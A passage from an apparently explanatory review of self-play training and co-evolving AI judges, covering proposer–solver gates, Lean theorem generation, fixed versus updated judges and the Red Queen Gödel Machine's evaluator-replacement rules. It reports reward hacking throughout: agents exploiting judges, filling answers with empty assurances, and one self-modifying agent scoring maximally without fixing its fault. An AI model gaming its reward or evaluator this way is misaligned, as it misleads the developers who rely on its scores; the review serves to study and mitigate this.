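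Another run suggests that even a 5% leak isn't safe. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then opened it by 5%. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400. By step 450 it was 0.420, against 0.674 for the strict run, and at step 500 it was 0.481 against 0.686. Yet the same leak had only a mild effect when it was present from the start. Runs may vary a good deal, or the damage may build up before it appears in validation. In either case, several hundred normal steps were poor evidence that the next hundred would be normal.

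These thresholds are stricter than theory for fixed tasks suggests. Pu and colleagues cite a proof by Rad and colleagues that training on a noisy check becomes harmful when the check is worse than chance. Yet the loop collapsed with a gate that admitted every valid program and 40% of the invalid ones, which is much better than chance. In self-play, a bad task affects the proposer as well as the solver, so it can lead to more bad tasks.

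A strict gate can also leave the solver short of new tasks. Late in training it admitted fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs, and after about 440 steps the solver had learned all it could from repeating old tasks. A looser gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop, which would mean relying again on people or another external source.

### Valid theorems that teach nothing

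Formal mathematics allows a stricter check than running a program twice. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a proposer can still fill such a system with poor tasks.

The explicit outer objective was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, most of them from existing collections of mathematics problems. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one as a stepping stone. The solver made eight attempts at every theorem, and Lean checked the proofs. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer earned one minus the solver's success rate, and nothing for theorems the solver never proved. It also earned nothing for the easiest 30% of each batch.

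Over a long run, a proposer with only this reward learned to write convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them ended in an "or" statement, such as "A, or B, or C is true", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is, so a solver can fail many times by pursuing the wrong part and then succeed by finding the right one. This is probably why such theorems earned high rewards, since the reward is largest for tasks the solver rarely solves. Every rewarded theorem had a valid proof, so a validity check would not have rejected any of them.

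To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide. It is a copy of the starting model that receives no training during self-play. It gives each new theorem three marks: relevance to the unsolved theorem (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4), and whether the theorem has redundant premises (0 or 1). If complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is zero. Otherwise it is:

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), with a minimum of zero

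The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by its reward for difficulty. Suppose the solver attempts each of two new theorems eight times and proves each once, so both earn 0.875 for difficulty. The Guide rates both 4 for relevance. One has a simple conclusion and no redundant premises, so its score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and its total reward is about 6.1. The other ends in a string of unrelated "or" clauses, so its complexity is at least 3 and its reward is zero. The program then rescales the rewards within each batch without changing their order.

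With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions and the length of the theorems stayed close to those of the original collection throughout the run. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rubric penalises almost exactly those features. The number of original theorems proved is a better test, since neither the Guide nor the proposer could influence what counted as a proof. Bailey and colleagues estimated from the progress curves that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point advantage is real but small. Even without the Guide, self-play clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. The bizarre theorems mostly wasted effort but didn't make the solver worse.

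Simpler remedies worked less well. A frozen proposer can't learn to exploit its reward, but the solver soon mastered everything it produced and ended up making less progress than with a trained proposer and no Guide. When the proposer wrote theorems without seeing an unsolved one, self-play brought no benefit over ordinary training. In another version, a different training algorithm made the solver's attempts at a theorem nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer earned no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. This was another case of disengagement, caused this time by the solver's loss of variety.

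The Guide's standards came from people. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues repeatedly read the generated theorems, identified flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The instructions therefore reflect faults that people had already seen. A longer run or a stronger proposer could produce theorems with a fault that the rubric doesn't mention, and someone would have to notice it. Bailey and colleagues also briefly trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from another model, GPT-4.1 mini, so that it would format its scores correctly. They expect that the hardest problems will require a Guide that learns, which would add the difficulties of a trained judge.

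*CompassPlay* shows that a new reward can easily create a new fault. It rewards the proposer for tasks that would push the solver's weights in the same direction as a set of reference solutions would. In Lean, the reference was the solver's own proof of a theorem that the proposer could see. The proposer learned to copy that theorem, often changing only the names. By round 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced this to below 0.5%. On coding, where the reference was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw, the method beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points without any such correction.

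### A small penalty that stopped the questions

Whether self-play works can depend on whether a reward is zero or slightly negative. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions using a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, searches for related facts and writes a question that leads to that answer. The answers come from a fixed pool of 50,000 that the researchers drew from public training data, so the proposer controls only the questions.

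The gate is also a language model, and it must answer the question without searching, using only the documents the proposer found. If it can't, the question isn't used for training. The proposer can exploit this check. If it has found five biographies, it can generate the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which the gate can easily answer from those five documents but a solver searching the whole encyclopedia can't. Lu and colleagues therefore added unrelated documents to the ones the gate receives. Adding four worked best, while adding seven interfered with the check and lowered performance.

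In the standard version, the proposer receives zero reward for a question that fails the gate. The share of valid questions rose from almost none to about half during training. When Lu and colleagues instead applied a penalty of −0.1 for each failed question, the share fell towards zero and the proposer's output became increasingly random.

The cause was the proposer's training algorithm, which made each question more likely in proportion to its reward, so a reward of zero changed nothing and a negative reward made the question less likely. Suppose 95 of 100 questions fail, earning −0.1 each, and the other five earn 0.5 each. The failures contribute −9.5 in total and the valid questions 2.5, so most of the training steers the proposer away from what it just wrote without showing it what to write instead. Most of the alternatives are also invalid and earn further penalties.

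The solver's reward rose only because the program filled the gaps in each batch with old questions, which the solver became very good at answering.

Absolute Zero penalises invalid tasks ten times as heavily, at −1, yet it trained stably. It first subtracts from each reward the average for that role and type of task. With the same 95 failures at −1 and five successes at 0.5, the average is −0.925, so each failure counts as only −0.075 and each success as 1.425. Subtracting the average may explain the contrasting results, but nobody has tested this directly.

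### Bad tasks or bad rewards

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on which tasks enter training, and that work on better rewards treats a symptom. Bailey and colleagues attribute the failure of long runs to the proposer's reward. The two groups studied different failures. In the gate experiments, the solver lost an ability it already had because it trained on tasks without a definite answer. In the Lean experiments, the solver kept improving, but more slowly than it could have, because the tasks were valid but useless. A validity check can prevent only the first of these failures. Pu and colleagues regard the gate and the Guide as separate measures that a system could combine.

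The search experiments show that neither diagnosis is complete. The penalty ruined the proposer even with the gate fully in place, so a gate isn't sufficient under every reward, although it was under the three combinations that Pu and colleagues tested. Removing the gate from Search Self-play didn't cause a collapse. On simple questions, the model scored 48.2 before training, 49.5 after training without the gate and 60.0 after training with it. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, the scores were 36.5, 36.7 and 41.6. Training without the gate barely raised the scores, but it did no visible harm. The lack of harm is likely due to the fixed pool of answers, since no question could change what counted as correct.

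The loops that stayed useful had an outside reference wherever the proposer could otherwise have cheated. Python, Lean or the pool of known facts served this purpose for answers, and the unsolved theorems and the human-written rubric served it for the choice of tasks. An outside reference for answers did not protect the choice of tasks, nor did one for the choice of tasks protect the answers.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. The gate experiments used models with 4 billion weights, the Lean experiments used models with 7 billion, and the largest search model had 32 billion, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. Larger models could reduce or increase the risk. A stronger solver is right more often at the start, which makes agreement a better guide to truth, but a stronger proposer may be better at finding whatever the gate and the rubric miss.

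The choice of subject matters at least as much, because running a program or checking a proof takes very little effort and leaves little room for argument. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to simulated apps and households. Its proposer must first carry out its own task, and the software saves the resulting state of the simulation as the reference. An agent trained this way completed 59.7% of the tasks in an app benchmark, close to the 62.7% completed by an agent trained on human-written tasks. A version that invented tasks without trying them and treated the solver's most common result as correct scored 29.5%, not far above the untrained agent's 25.2%.

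Explorer-Zero still needs a simulated world that software can reset and compare exactly. Its check confirms that an agent reached the same state as the proposer but, as Liu and colleagues point out, doesn't show that the task was safe or appropriate. A proposer could carry out a harmful task and save the result, and the task would still pass as valid. Tasks such as giving advice or writing a report have no saved state to compare and no program to run twice, so the check has to rely on another model's opinion.

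## When the judge is trained alongside the agents it scores

When a model scores the agents, designers can keep it fixed while the agents change or let it change with them. Researchers have found serious problems with both choices.

### One model in three roles

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, trained one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as proposer, solver and judge at once. The judge has no answer key. It follows a rubric that people wrote, with scores from 1 to 10. An answer with any factual, logical or calculation error should get at most 3, and only a flawless one should get 8 or more. A similar rubric for questions gives the lowest scores to unsolvable or contradictory ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, these scores enter the rewards as follows:

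- **Proposer:** the average of the judge's score for the question, the question's difficulty (1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's answers) and a format score.
- **Solver:** the average of the judge's score for the answer and a format score.
- **Judge:** a format score alone, which is 1 if its response contains exactly one readable score.

A judge that approves a false answer gets the same reward as one that rejects it. The judge still changes during training because all three roles share one set of weights, but no reward trains it to give correct verdicts.

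The proposer's reward also lacks Absolute Zero's rule that a task nobody solves earns nothing. Suppose the judge gives these scores to three well-formatted questions:

| Question | Judge's score for the question | Average score for the answers | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and hard | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Unsolvable | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Clear and easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

The unsolvable question gets a higher reward than the clear, easy one. A filter keeps the unsolvable question out of the solver's training pool by admitting only questions that score at least 0.7, but the judge also assigns that score. Removing the filter lowered the average benchmark score from 59.9 to 56.2, the largest drop from any change the researchers tried.

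The untrained model scored 55.3. Training raised this to 58.5 when it started from 16 questions the model had written, and to 59.9 when it started from 967 questions, without answers, from existing datasets. However, the score still reached 57.8 when Chen and colleagues did not train the solver role. More than half of the gain thus appeared without any reward for good answers, presumably because training the other two roles also changed the shared weights. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the judge's scores were accurate.

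### Why a fixed judge fails

A fixed judge makes the same mistakes throughout training, so an agent has thousands of chances to find them. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a judge that received a mathematics problem, the reference answer and the agent's response. The judge estimated the probability that the response was correct, and its verdict was right on 89% of a separate set of test cases.

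Around step 120 of training, the agent's reward neared the maximum of 1.0, while its accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52%. The finished model scored 29.7%, down from 54.6% before training. So giving the judge an answer key doesn't keep the reward accurate if the agent can distort how the judge uses the key.

A fixed judge can also stop being useful even when no agent exploits it. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed judge with one trained alongside the agents. The two runs stayed close for three rounds, then the fixed-judge run levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the solver's answers becoming so good that the fixed judge's scores no longer separated better ones from worse ones. This resembles disengagement in older co-evolving populations, except that here the judge causes it.

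Even outside training, a fixed judge can become less reliable. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which an unchanged judge's verdicts match people's less and less because users start submitting different cases.

### Why a moving judge fails

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used a model's current weights to score its own answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems. After each solution, the same model was given the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

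At first this worked almost as well as training on the true answers, raising accuracy from about 30% to over 90%. When the researchers kept training far past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and repeated the answer many times, with empty assurances that it had to be right. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question suggests.

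When Rentschler and Roberts added more judges, averaging the model's own verdict with those of three frozen models from other developers, accuracy still collapsed late in training. The agent had found patterns that most of the judges approved.

They then repeated the long run, this time including the correct answers in the judge's instructions for a small share of the problems. The agent never saw these answers. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it had answers to 1%.

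On a problem with a known answer, the judge can compare the agent's number with the correct one, so confident phrasing around a wrong answer earns little. The agent receives the same kind of prompt either way, so it cannot limit empty assurances to the problems without known answers. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few known answers were enough. On an ordinary problem, raising the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the reward. On a problem with a known answer, a correct solution rated 99% earns about 4.6 more than a wrong one rated 1%, a difference about 48 times as large. The training algorithm doesn't rescale rewards to even out these differences. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

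The 1% figure may not carry over to other systems, because the test used one small model and problems with whole-number answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, cites a different method in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. The principle has wider support. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how an agent's environment will respond and can raise its score by inserting praise for its own output. The researchers addressed this by basing part of the reward on a fixed rule that no judge's bias could affect.

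### What enters when the judge is updated

Cooper and J-Zero both train their judges repeatedly, but from very different information. Each step in Cooper works as follows:

1. The agent writes 16 responses to each problem, the judge scores them and the training algorithm updates the agent.
2. Math-Verify, a program with fixed rules, compares the responses with the reference answer. Cooper picks one that the program accepts.
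3. A language model rewrites this response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and tries again if Math-Verify doesn't reject the result.
4. The judge trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

Every update therefore uses a reference answer and a verdict from a program that the agent can't alter. Math-Verify suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test by Hong and colleagues, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct. Its rejections are much less reliable. Of the 738 responses it rejected, 204 were correct, and most of those were rejected because they used an unexpected format. Cooper reduces this problem by corrupting a response before checking that Math-Verify rejects it.

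The researchers trained two small models and averaged their scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Fixed judge | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Judge updated by Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Updating the judge prevented the collapse, and the judge's accuracy stayed close to 90%. But training this way was only half a point better than using Math-Verify without a judge. Cooper makes a learned judge safe to train against mainly on tasks where a simple program could already score the answers, and it can't update the judge on tasks without reference answers.

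J-Zero is meant for such tasks. Its judge starts as a ready-made reward model, separate from the proposer and solver. At each round, Chu and colleagues train it on pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

- **The solver's answer over the proposer's.** Only the solver has trained to answer well, so its answer should be better.
- **A combined answer over a direct one.** The proposer splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. This should beat the solver's attempt at the whole task.

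These updates use no outside labels or correct answers. People supplied the two assumptions about which response is better, and the judge never scores its own training data. The researchers checked the assumptions by having a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the responses. In the first round, Claude preferred the solver's answer in 87.9% of the first kind of pair, but preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of the second kind. The judge trained on equal numbers of both, so only about 55% of its first-round training labels agreed with Claude. Labels for the second kind were reliable from the fourth round onwards, while agreement on the first kind fell to about 66%.

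With Qwen3-4B-Base as proposer and solver, J-Zero raised the average score over ten rounds from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Runs with a fixed judge reached 52.7 and 16.4, so training the judge added 1.7 and 4.4 points, less than half of each gain. With a Llama model as proposer and solver, the whole method added only about 1 point to the average of the two scores.

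The judge also improved on RM-Bench, a test of reward models whose labels come from outside the loop. Its accuracy on the hardest pairs, where the better response has the plainer style, rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. This is good evidence that its training did more than reinforce a preference for polished prose. Outside tests also influenced the outcome, because the researchers' rule was to stop each run when its average benchmark score began to fall and keep the version from before the decline.

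### Does training the judge solve reward hacking?

Hong and colleagues conclude that updating the judge during training is an effective way to combat reward hacking, but their experiment supports this only for a judge that also receives new, checked examples at every step. They compared that judge with a fixed one and didn't test a judge that was updated without such examples.

Rentschler and Roberts tested a judge that changed during training, and it failed. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar comparison in which the reward was a model's confidence in its own output. The agent exploited a frozen version near step 100, while a version that changed with the agent held for 150 steps, but longer runs elsewhere also collapsed. Updating the judge seems only to delay failure. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports experiments on simpler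 learning agents that point to the same dilemma. In one task, a frozen reward model led to a collapse in true performance, but the paper argues that a reward model that kept learning from every experience would learn to reward the hack.

Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from other systems. They cite URPO, in which rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable judge. They recommend either using outside preference data or training the judge against the agent's latest exploits. J-Zero is the best counterexample so far, since it ran for ten rounds without new outside labels. But its judge began with knowledge that the agents didn't supply. The solver also trained for only 150 steps over those ten rounds, and failures in other systems often appeared later than that.

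Training one set of weights both to do a task and to evaluate it can cause harm even when the reward is accurate. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) rewarded a coding model for passing real software tests and also trained it to compare its own programs and repair the faulty ones. The model passed 59.3% of its training problems in the first round and 69.6% in the last, but its score on a separate benchmark fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4%. Although the tests kept the reward accurate, the model's outputs drifted about 34 times further from the original model's than they did at the same stage of training on test results alone. The benchmark drop was about four problems out of 164 in a single run, and most of the extra training was on repair rather than judging.

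### Errors that agent and judge share

If the judge and the agents share blind spots, as Wang and colleagues warn, every score inside the system would look excellent despite the errors. Separate models can also share blind spots, because they learned from similar text and respond to similar signs of quality.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to produce more of the answers it accepted. The model never saw the correct answers in either role, and training did not use them. Zhou made it answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%.

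Zhou then gave the answers to other judges that had taken no part in the training. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each accepted at the first and second rounds:

| Judge | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the agent's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

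Training against one judge had produced wrong answers that the other judges also accepted. When Zhou trained the agent to satisfy three judges at once, a fourth judge not used in the reward accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. A second model's approval is therefore poor evidence that the first judge is right. This matters for J-Zero because its scores on open-ended tasks came from other language models.

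The measurement that exposes a shared error is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, using true answers that neither the judge nor the agent has seen. If *a* is the agent's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers accepted and *m* the share of correct answers rejected, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *m*

Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 90% of wrong ones. The gap between its acceptance rate and the agent's accuracy is 72 percentage points when the agent is right 20% of the time, but only 9 points when the agent is right 90% of the time. Developers who watch only the gap could think the judge has become more reliable when only the agent has improved, so they also need to track *f*, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts.

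Shared errors aren't inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate became inflated in only three of five runs. The judge also accepted just 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's, compared with 72% when its instructions only told it to recompute.

This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. It made the smallest judge slightly worse on programming tasks. It also depends on the judge and agent making different mistakes, which is least certain when they share weights. If both independently reach the same wrong answer, the judge will accept it.

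Advice and moral arguments have no single answer that can be written down in advance, so people have to label examples, and the choice of examples matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the small set used to tune it but only 51.9% of the full set. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that trained on moral arguments with its own scores as rewards and became more decisive without judging better. On arguments written by people, the judge's overall preference most often matched its preference for good rhetoric, but on the model's own arguments, rhetoric was the least linked to the reward of the three qualities measured. A test on human writing would have been misleading about what the judge was rewarding, so the labelled examples need to include the agent's own recent output.

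## The Red Queen Gödel Machine and rules for replacing an evaluator

The judges in the previous section changed a little at every training step. The Red Queen Gödel Machine instead keeps a judge fixed for long stretches and replaces it only when another does better on a test that neither can alter. It belongs to a family of programs that rewrite their own code and differ mainly in the evidence they require before keeping a change.

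### From proofs to test scores

Jürgen Schmidhuber described the original Gödel machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The program starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code and a utility function, which is a formula for how well things are going. It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise utility more than continuing to search for a better rewrite would. A later summary, *2006* (2007), adds that the machine may destroy its own proof searcher if it proves that this helps. The proof rules out changes that lower utility, but it doesn't show whether the people who defined the utility function left out something important.

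Nobody can prove such things about programs built on language models, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent. At each iteration it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring, and that agent edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if the new version can still edit code. The underlying language model stays frozen. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Two of that agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so the system would not have produced it if it had kept only improvements.

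Zhang and colleagues also found reward hacking in a side experiment that scored agents on how well they fixed a fault in which the language model generated false claims that it had used a tool. One agent got the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes to its code, without fixing the fault. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67, so choosing by score alone would have selected the agent that cheated.

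The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, changed how the search picks agents to develop. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so the search pools the agent's results with those of all its descendants. For example, if agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 60, their pooled success rate is 40%. If agent B solves 10 of 20 and its descendants solve 45 of 60, their pooled rate is 69%. The search therefore favours B, even though A's own score is higher.

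### Freezing, comparing and erasing

Iacob and colleagues kept this search method and let the evaluators evolve too. Each entry in their archive is a folder of code. It contains agents that do the work, such as a paper writer, and evaluators, such as a paper reviewer. As in Hyperagents, a meta agent edits the code, but it can't change the software that runs the search and records the scores. The search works in periods called epochs:

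1. The program freezes one evaluator for each kind of work that needs one. That evaluator scores every agent's work until the epoch ends.
2. The program repeatedly either has a meta agent edit a folder to create a new one, or tests an existing folder on one task.
3. Some of these tests measure the archive's evaluators against an anchor. The anchors include conference decisions on real papers, human grades for mathematical proofs, and software changes already labelled as good or bad.
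4. At a checkpoint, the program compares the frozen evaluator with its challengers on the anchor. The highest score wins, and a tie keeps the current evaluator.
5. If the evaluator changes, the program erases every score that depended on the old one. A new epoch then begins.

The judge is frozen within an epoch, so an agent's score can't rise just because the judge has become more lenient. This removes the main difficulty with a moving proxy. But a frozen judge can stop being informative, as the fixed judge in the J-Zero comparison did. When Iacob and colleagues never replaced the reviewer, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's papers in the set that guides the search.

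Step 4 compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy because a long run of lucky answers is much less likely over 100 examples.

The program labels each score with the evaluators that affected it, so that it can erase the right scores in step 5. Suppose a coding agent has written 20 patches (software changes). Twelve pass the automatic tests, and the current reviewer accepts 18. If a stricter reviewer replaces the current one, the program deletes the 18 acceptances but keeps the 12 test results and the patches themselves. The new reviewer scores old patches only if the search returns to them.

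If the old reviewer's scores are not erased, they keep influencing which agents the search develops. When Iacob and colleagues ran the search without erasure, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a reviewer was replaced, and replacements eventually stopped as outdated scores accumulated. With erasure, each replacement permanently reordered the archive, though the strongest family of agents usually survived.

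### How much worse a replacement can be

If the program tested every candidate on every example in the anchor, a new evaluator would need a higher anchor score than the one it replaced. With 100 equally weighted examples, each new evaluator would have to get at least one more right, so the program could replace the evaluator at most 100 times.

Usually the program has tested each candidate on only some of the examples, so it compares estimates. Let *Q* be an evaluator's true score on the whole anchor, and let η (eta) be the largest error in any estimate. Iacob and colleagues prove that

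*Q*(new evaluator) ≥ *Q*(old evaluator) − 2η

The factor of 2 appears because the program can underrate the old evaluator and overrate the new one at the same time. With η = 0.03 and a current evaluator at 0.80, the worst case looks like this:

| Evaluator | True anchor score | Error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.800 | −0.030 | 0.770 |
| Challenger | 0.741 | +0.030 | 0.771 |

The challenger wins by 0.001 although it is really 0.059 worse. A challenger with a true value below 0.74 couldn't win, because its estimate would be below 0.77 even with the largest possible error in its favour.

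The bound applies to one replacement. A second worst-case replacement could lower the score to 0.68, and after five such replacements it could be 0.50. An evaluator could get that score by guessing at random on an anchor with equal numbers of good and bad examples.

This decline could only happen if the estimates kept changing. The challenger above won with an estimate of 0.771, and for this to happen again, its estimate would have to fall to 0.711 by the next checkpoint. If each evaluator's estimate never changed, the winning estimate could never fall, so the total loss over any number of replacements would be at most 0.06. Estimates do change as the program tests evaluators on more examples, but more examples also tend to make η smaller. The bound therefore allows a long decline, but it would take repeated bad luck.

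### Repeated replacements and a reused anchor

Medical statisticians have studied a similar decline, which they call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a regulator that approves updates to diagnostic software. An update had to improve either the share of ill patients the software detected or the share of healthy patients it cleared, and could lower the other by up to 0.05. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, with the two measures switching roles each time. Every two consecutive updates therefore lowered both measures by 0.0125, and twenty updates would lower both by 0.125.

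This decline happened when a regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by comparing each update with every version approved so far and limiting the expected number of bad approvals.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine has some protection of this kind, because displaced evaluators stay in the archive and can return to use. In one coding run, the program replaced the code reviewer 11 times but used only eight different reviewers, so some returned after being displaced. This could not have happened with exact scores and an unchanging test, so either the score estimates or the test had changed. Iacob and colleagues add new material to the test in some runs.

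Even if the program compares each evaluator with all its predecessors, it can still overfit by selecting evaluators that suit the particular examples in the anchor. The 2η bound doesn't address this either, because *Q* measures accuracy only on those examples. Suppose ten evaluators would each be right on 80% of all papers and make independent mistakes. On an anchor of 100 papers, the highest scorer would get about 86% on average. The program would promote it for an apparent gain of six points, but its expected accuracy on new papers would still be 80%.

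Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often a reused test set leads to such mistakes. A language model repeatedly proposed changes to a program that classifies land by its tree cover, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. The same 2,000 examples decided every promotion. A separate set of 50,000 examples, not used in the search, showed whether each change had really helped. When the best-scoring proposal always won, 75 of about 390 promotions over 30 runs brought no real improvement. A search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine made 34 false promotions out of about 190.

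Sun and colleagues avoided false promotions completely with a method called REUSE. The proposer learns only which change won, if any, and never sees a score. REUSE also divides a total error allowance, such as 5%, among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. With eight proposals per round, each proposal in the first round gets an allowance of about 0.16%. By the tenth round, if two changes have won, each proposal gets about two parts in a billion, so later changes need much stronger evidence.

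However, the false promotions did little harm to the final result. The search that always promoted the best-scoring proposal improved accuracy by 7.04 percentage points, and REUSE improved it by 7.02. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also discusses why reusing a benchmark can be less harmful than worst-case theory suggests. But in its stress tests, agents that could see individual validation examples and were told to maximise the score aggressively found strategies that didn't work elsewhere.

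Iacob and colleagues hide validation results from the meta agents, which removes the easiest way to overfit. But those results still determine which folders the search edits next, so some information leaks. Their replacement rule also sets no limit on total error, and their anchors are much smaller than 2,000 examples, with 114 labelled patches for the coding reviewers and 100 papers for the paper reviewers.

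*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a total allowance but tests each proposed change on newly drawn evidence. The first test gets half of the allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the shares never exceed the total. In one simulation, accepting changes after eight quick comparisons let in at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The paper's rule let in none but needed about nine times as much testing. An ordinary 5% test on each change did equally well in that simulation with slightly less testing.

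Changes in this system can't alter the evaluator, and Wu and colleagues require a separate argument before anyone replaces it. They also point out that an error allowance can't fix a badly chosen objective. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine the anchor stays fixed, so an error allowance could in principle govern evaluator replacements too. The allowance would make a false improvement on the anchor less likely, but it wouldn't make the anchor a better measure of what people want.

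### Better coders and more persuasive papers

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a baseline that used the same kind of search but kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the co-evolved coder solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the baseline's coder solved 21 (75.0%). With so few tasks, chance could easily explain the difference. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the co-evolved coder solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%) and the baseline's coder solved 116 (69.9%).

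It is also unclear how much the evolving reviewer contributed. The program had replaced the DeepSWE reviewer three times before it created the winning coder, and the reviewer's anchor score rose each time. Yet every reviewer in the run except the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so they gave the search almost no information about which patches were good. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. The winning coder may have benefited in another way, since most of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared.

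Paper writing has no automatic test, so the writer depended entirely on its reviewer. Each search's best writer produced 100 papers, and four automated reviewers then judged them:

| Automated reviewer | Papers accepted from the baseline writer | Papers accepted from the co-evolved writer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reviewer from the company Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
| Published reviewer from Hyperagents | 12% | 40% |
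| Reviewer from the baseline search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the co-evolved search | 10% | 31% |
| *Average* | *21.8%* | *40.5%* |

The last reviewer evolved in the same run as the winning writer and might favour it, but without that reviewer the average still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%. The longer search doesn't explain much of the gain either. Finding the winning writer took about five times as much computation as finding the baseline's writer, but another writer found with about the same computation as the baseline's reached 38.8%.

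The papers therefore became much more acceptable to automated reviewers, including three from outside the run. No human expert assessed the papers, so it is unknown whether their quality improved. Agreement among automated reviewers can't settle this, because in Zhou's experiments, training against one judge produced wrong answers that other judges also accepted. The reviewers' standards also differed widely, with one accepting 5% of the winning writer's papers and another accepting 86%.

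### Reviewers that favour machine-written papers

The baseline's reviewer accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written papers. A writer could exploit this preference, and the anchor couldn't reveal it because it contained only human-written papers.

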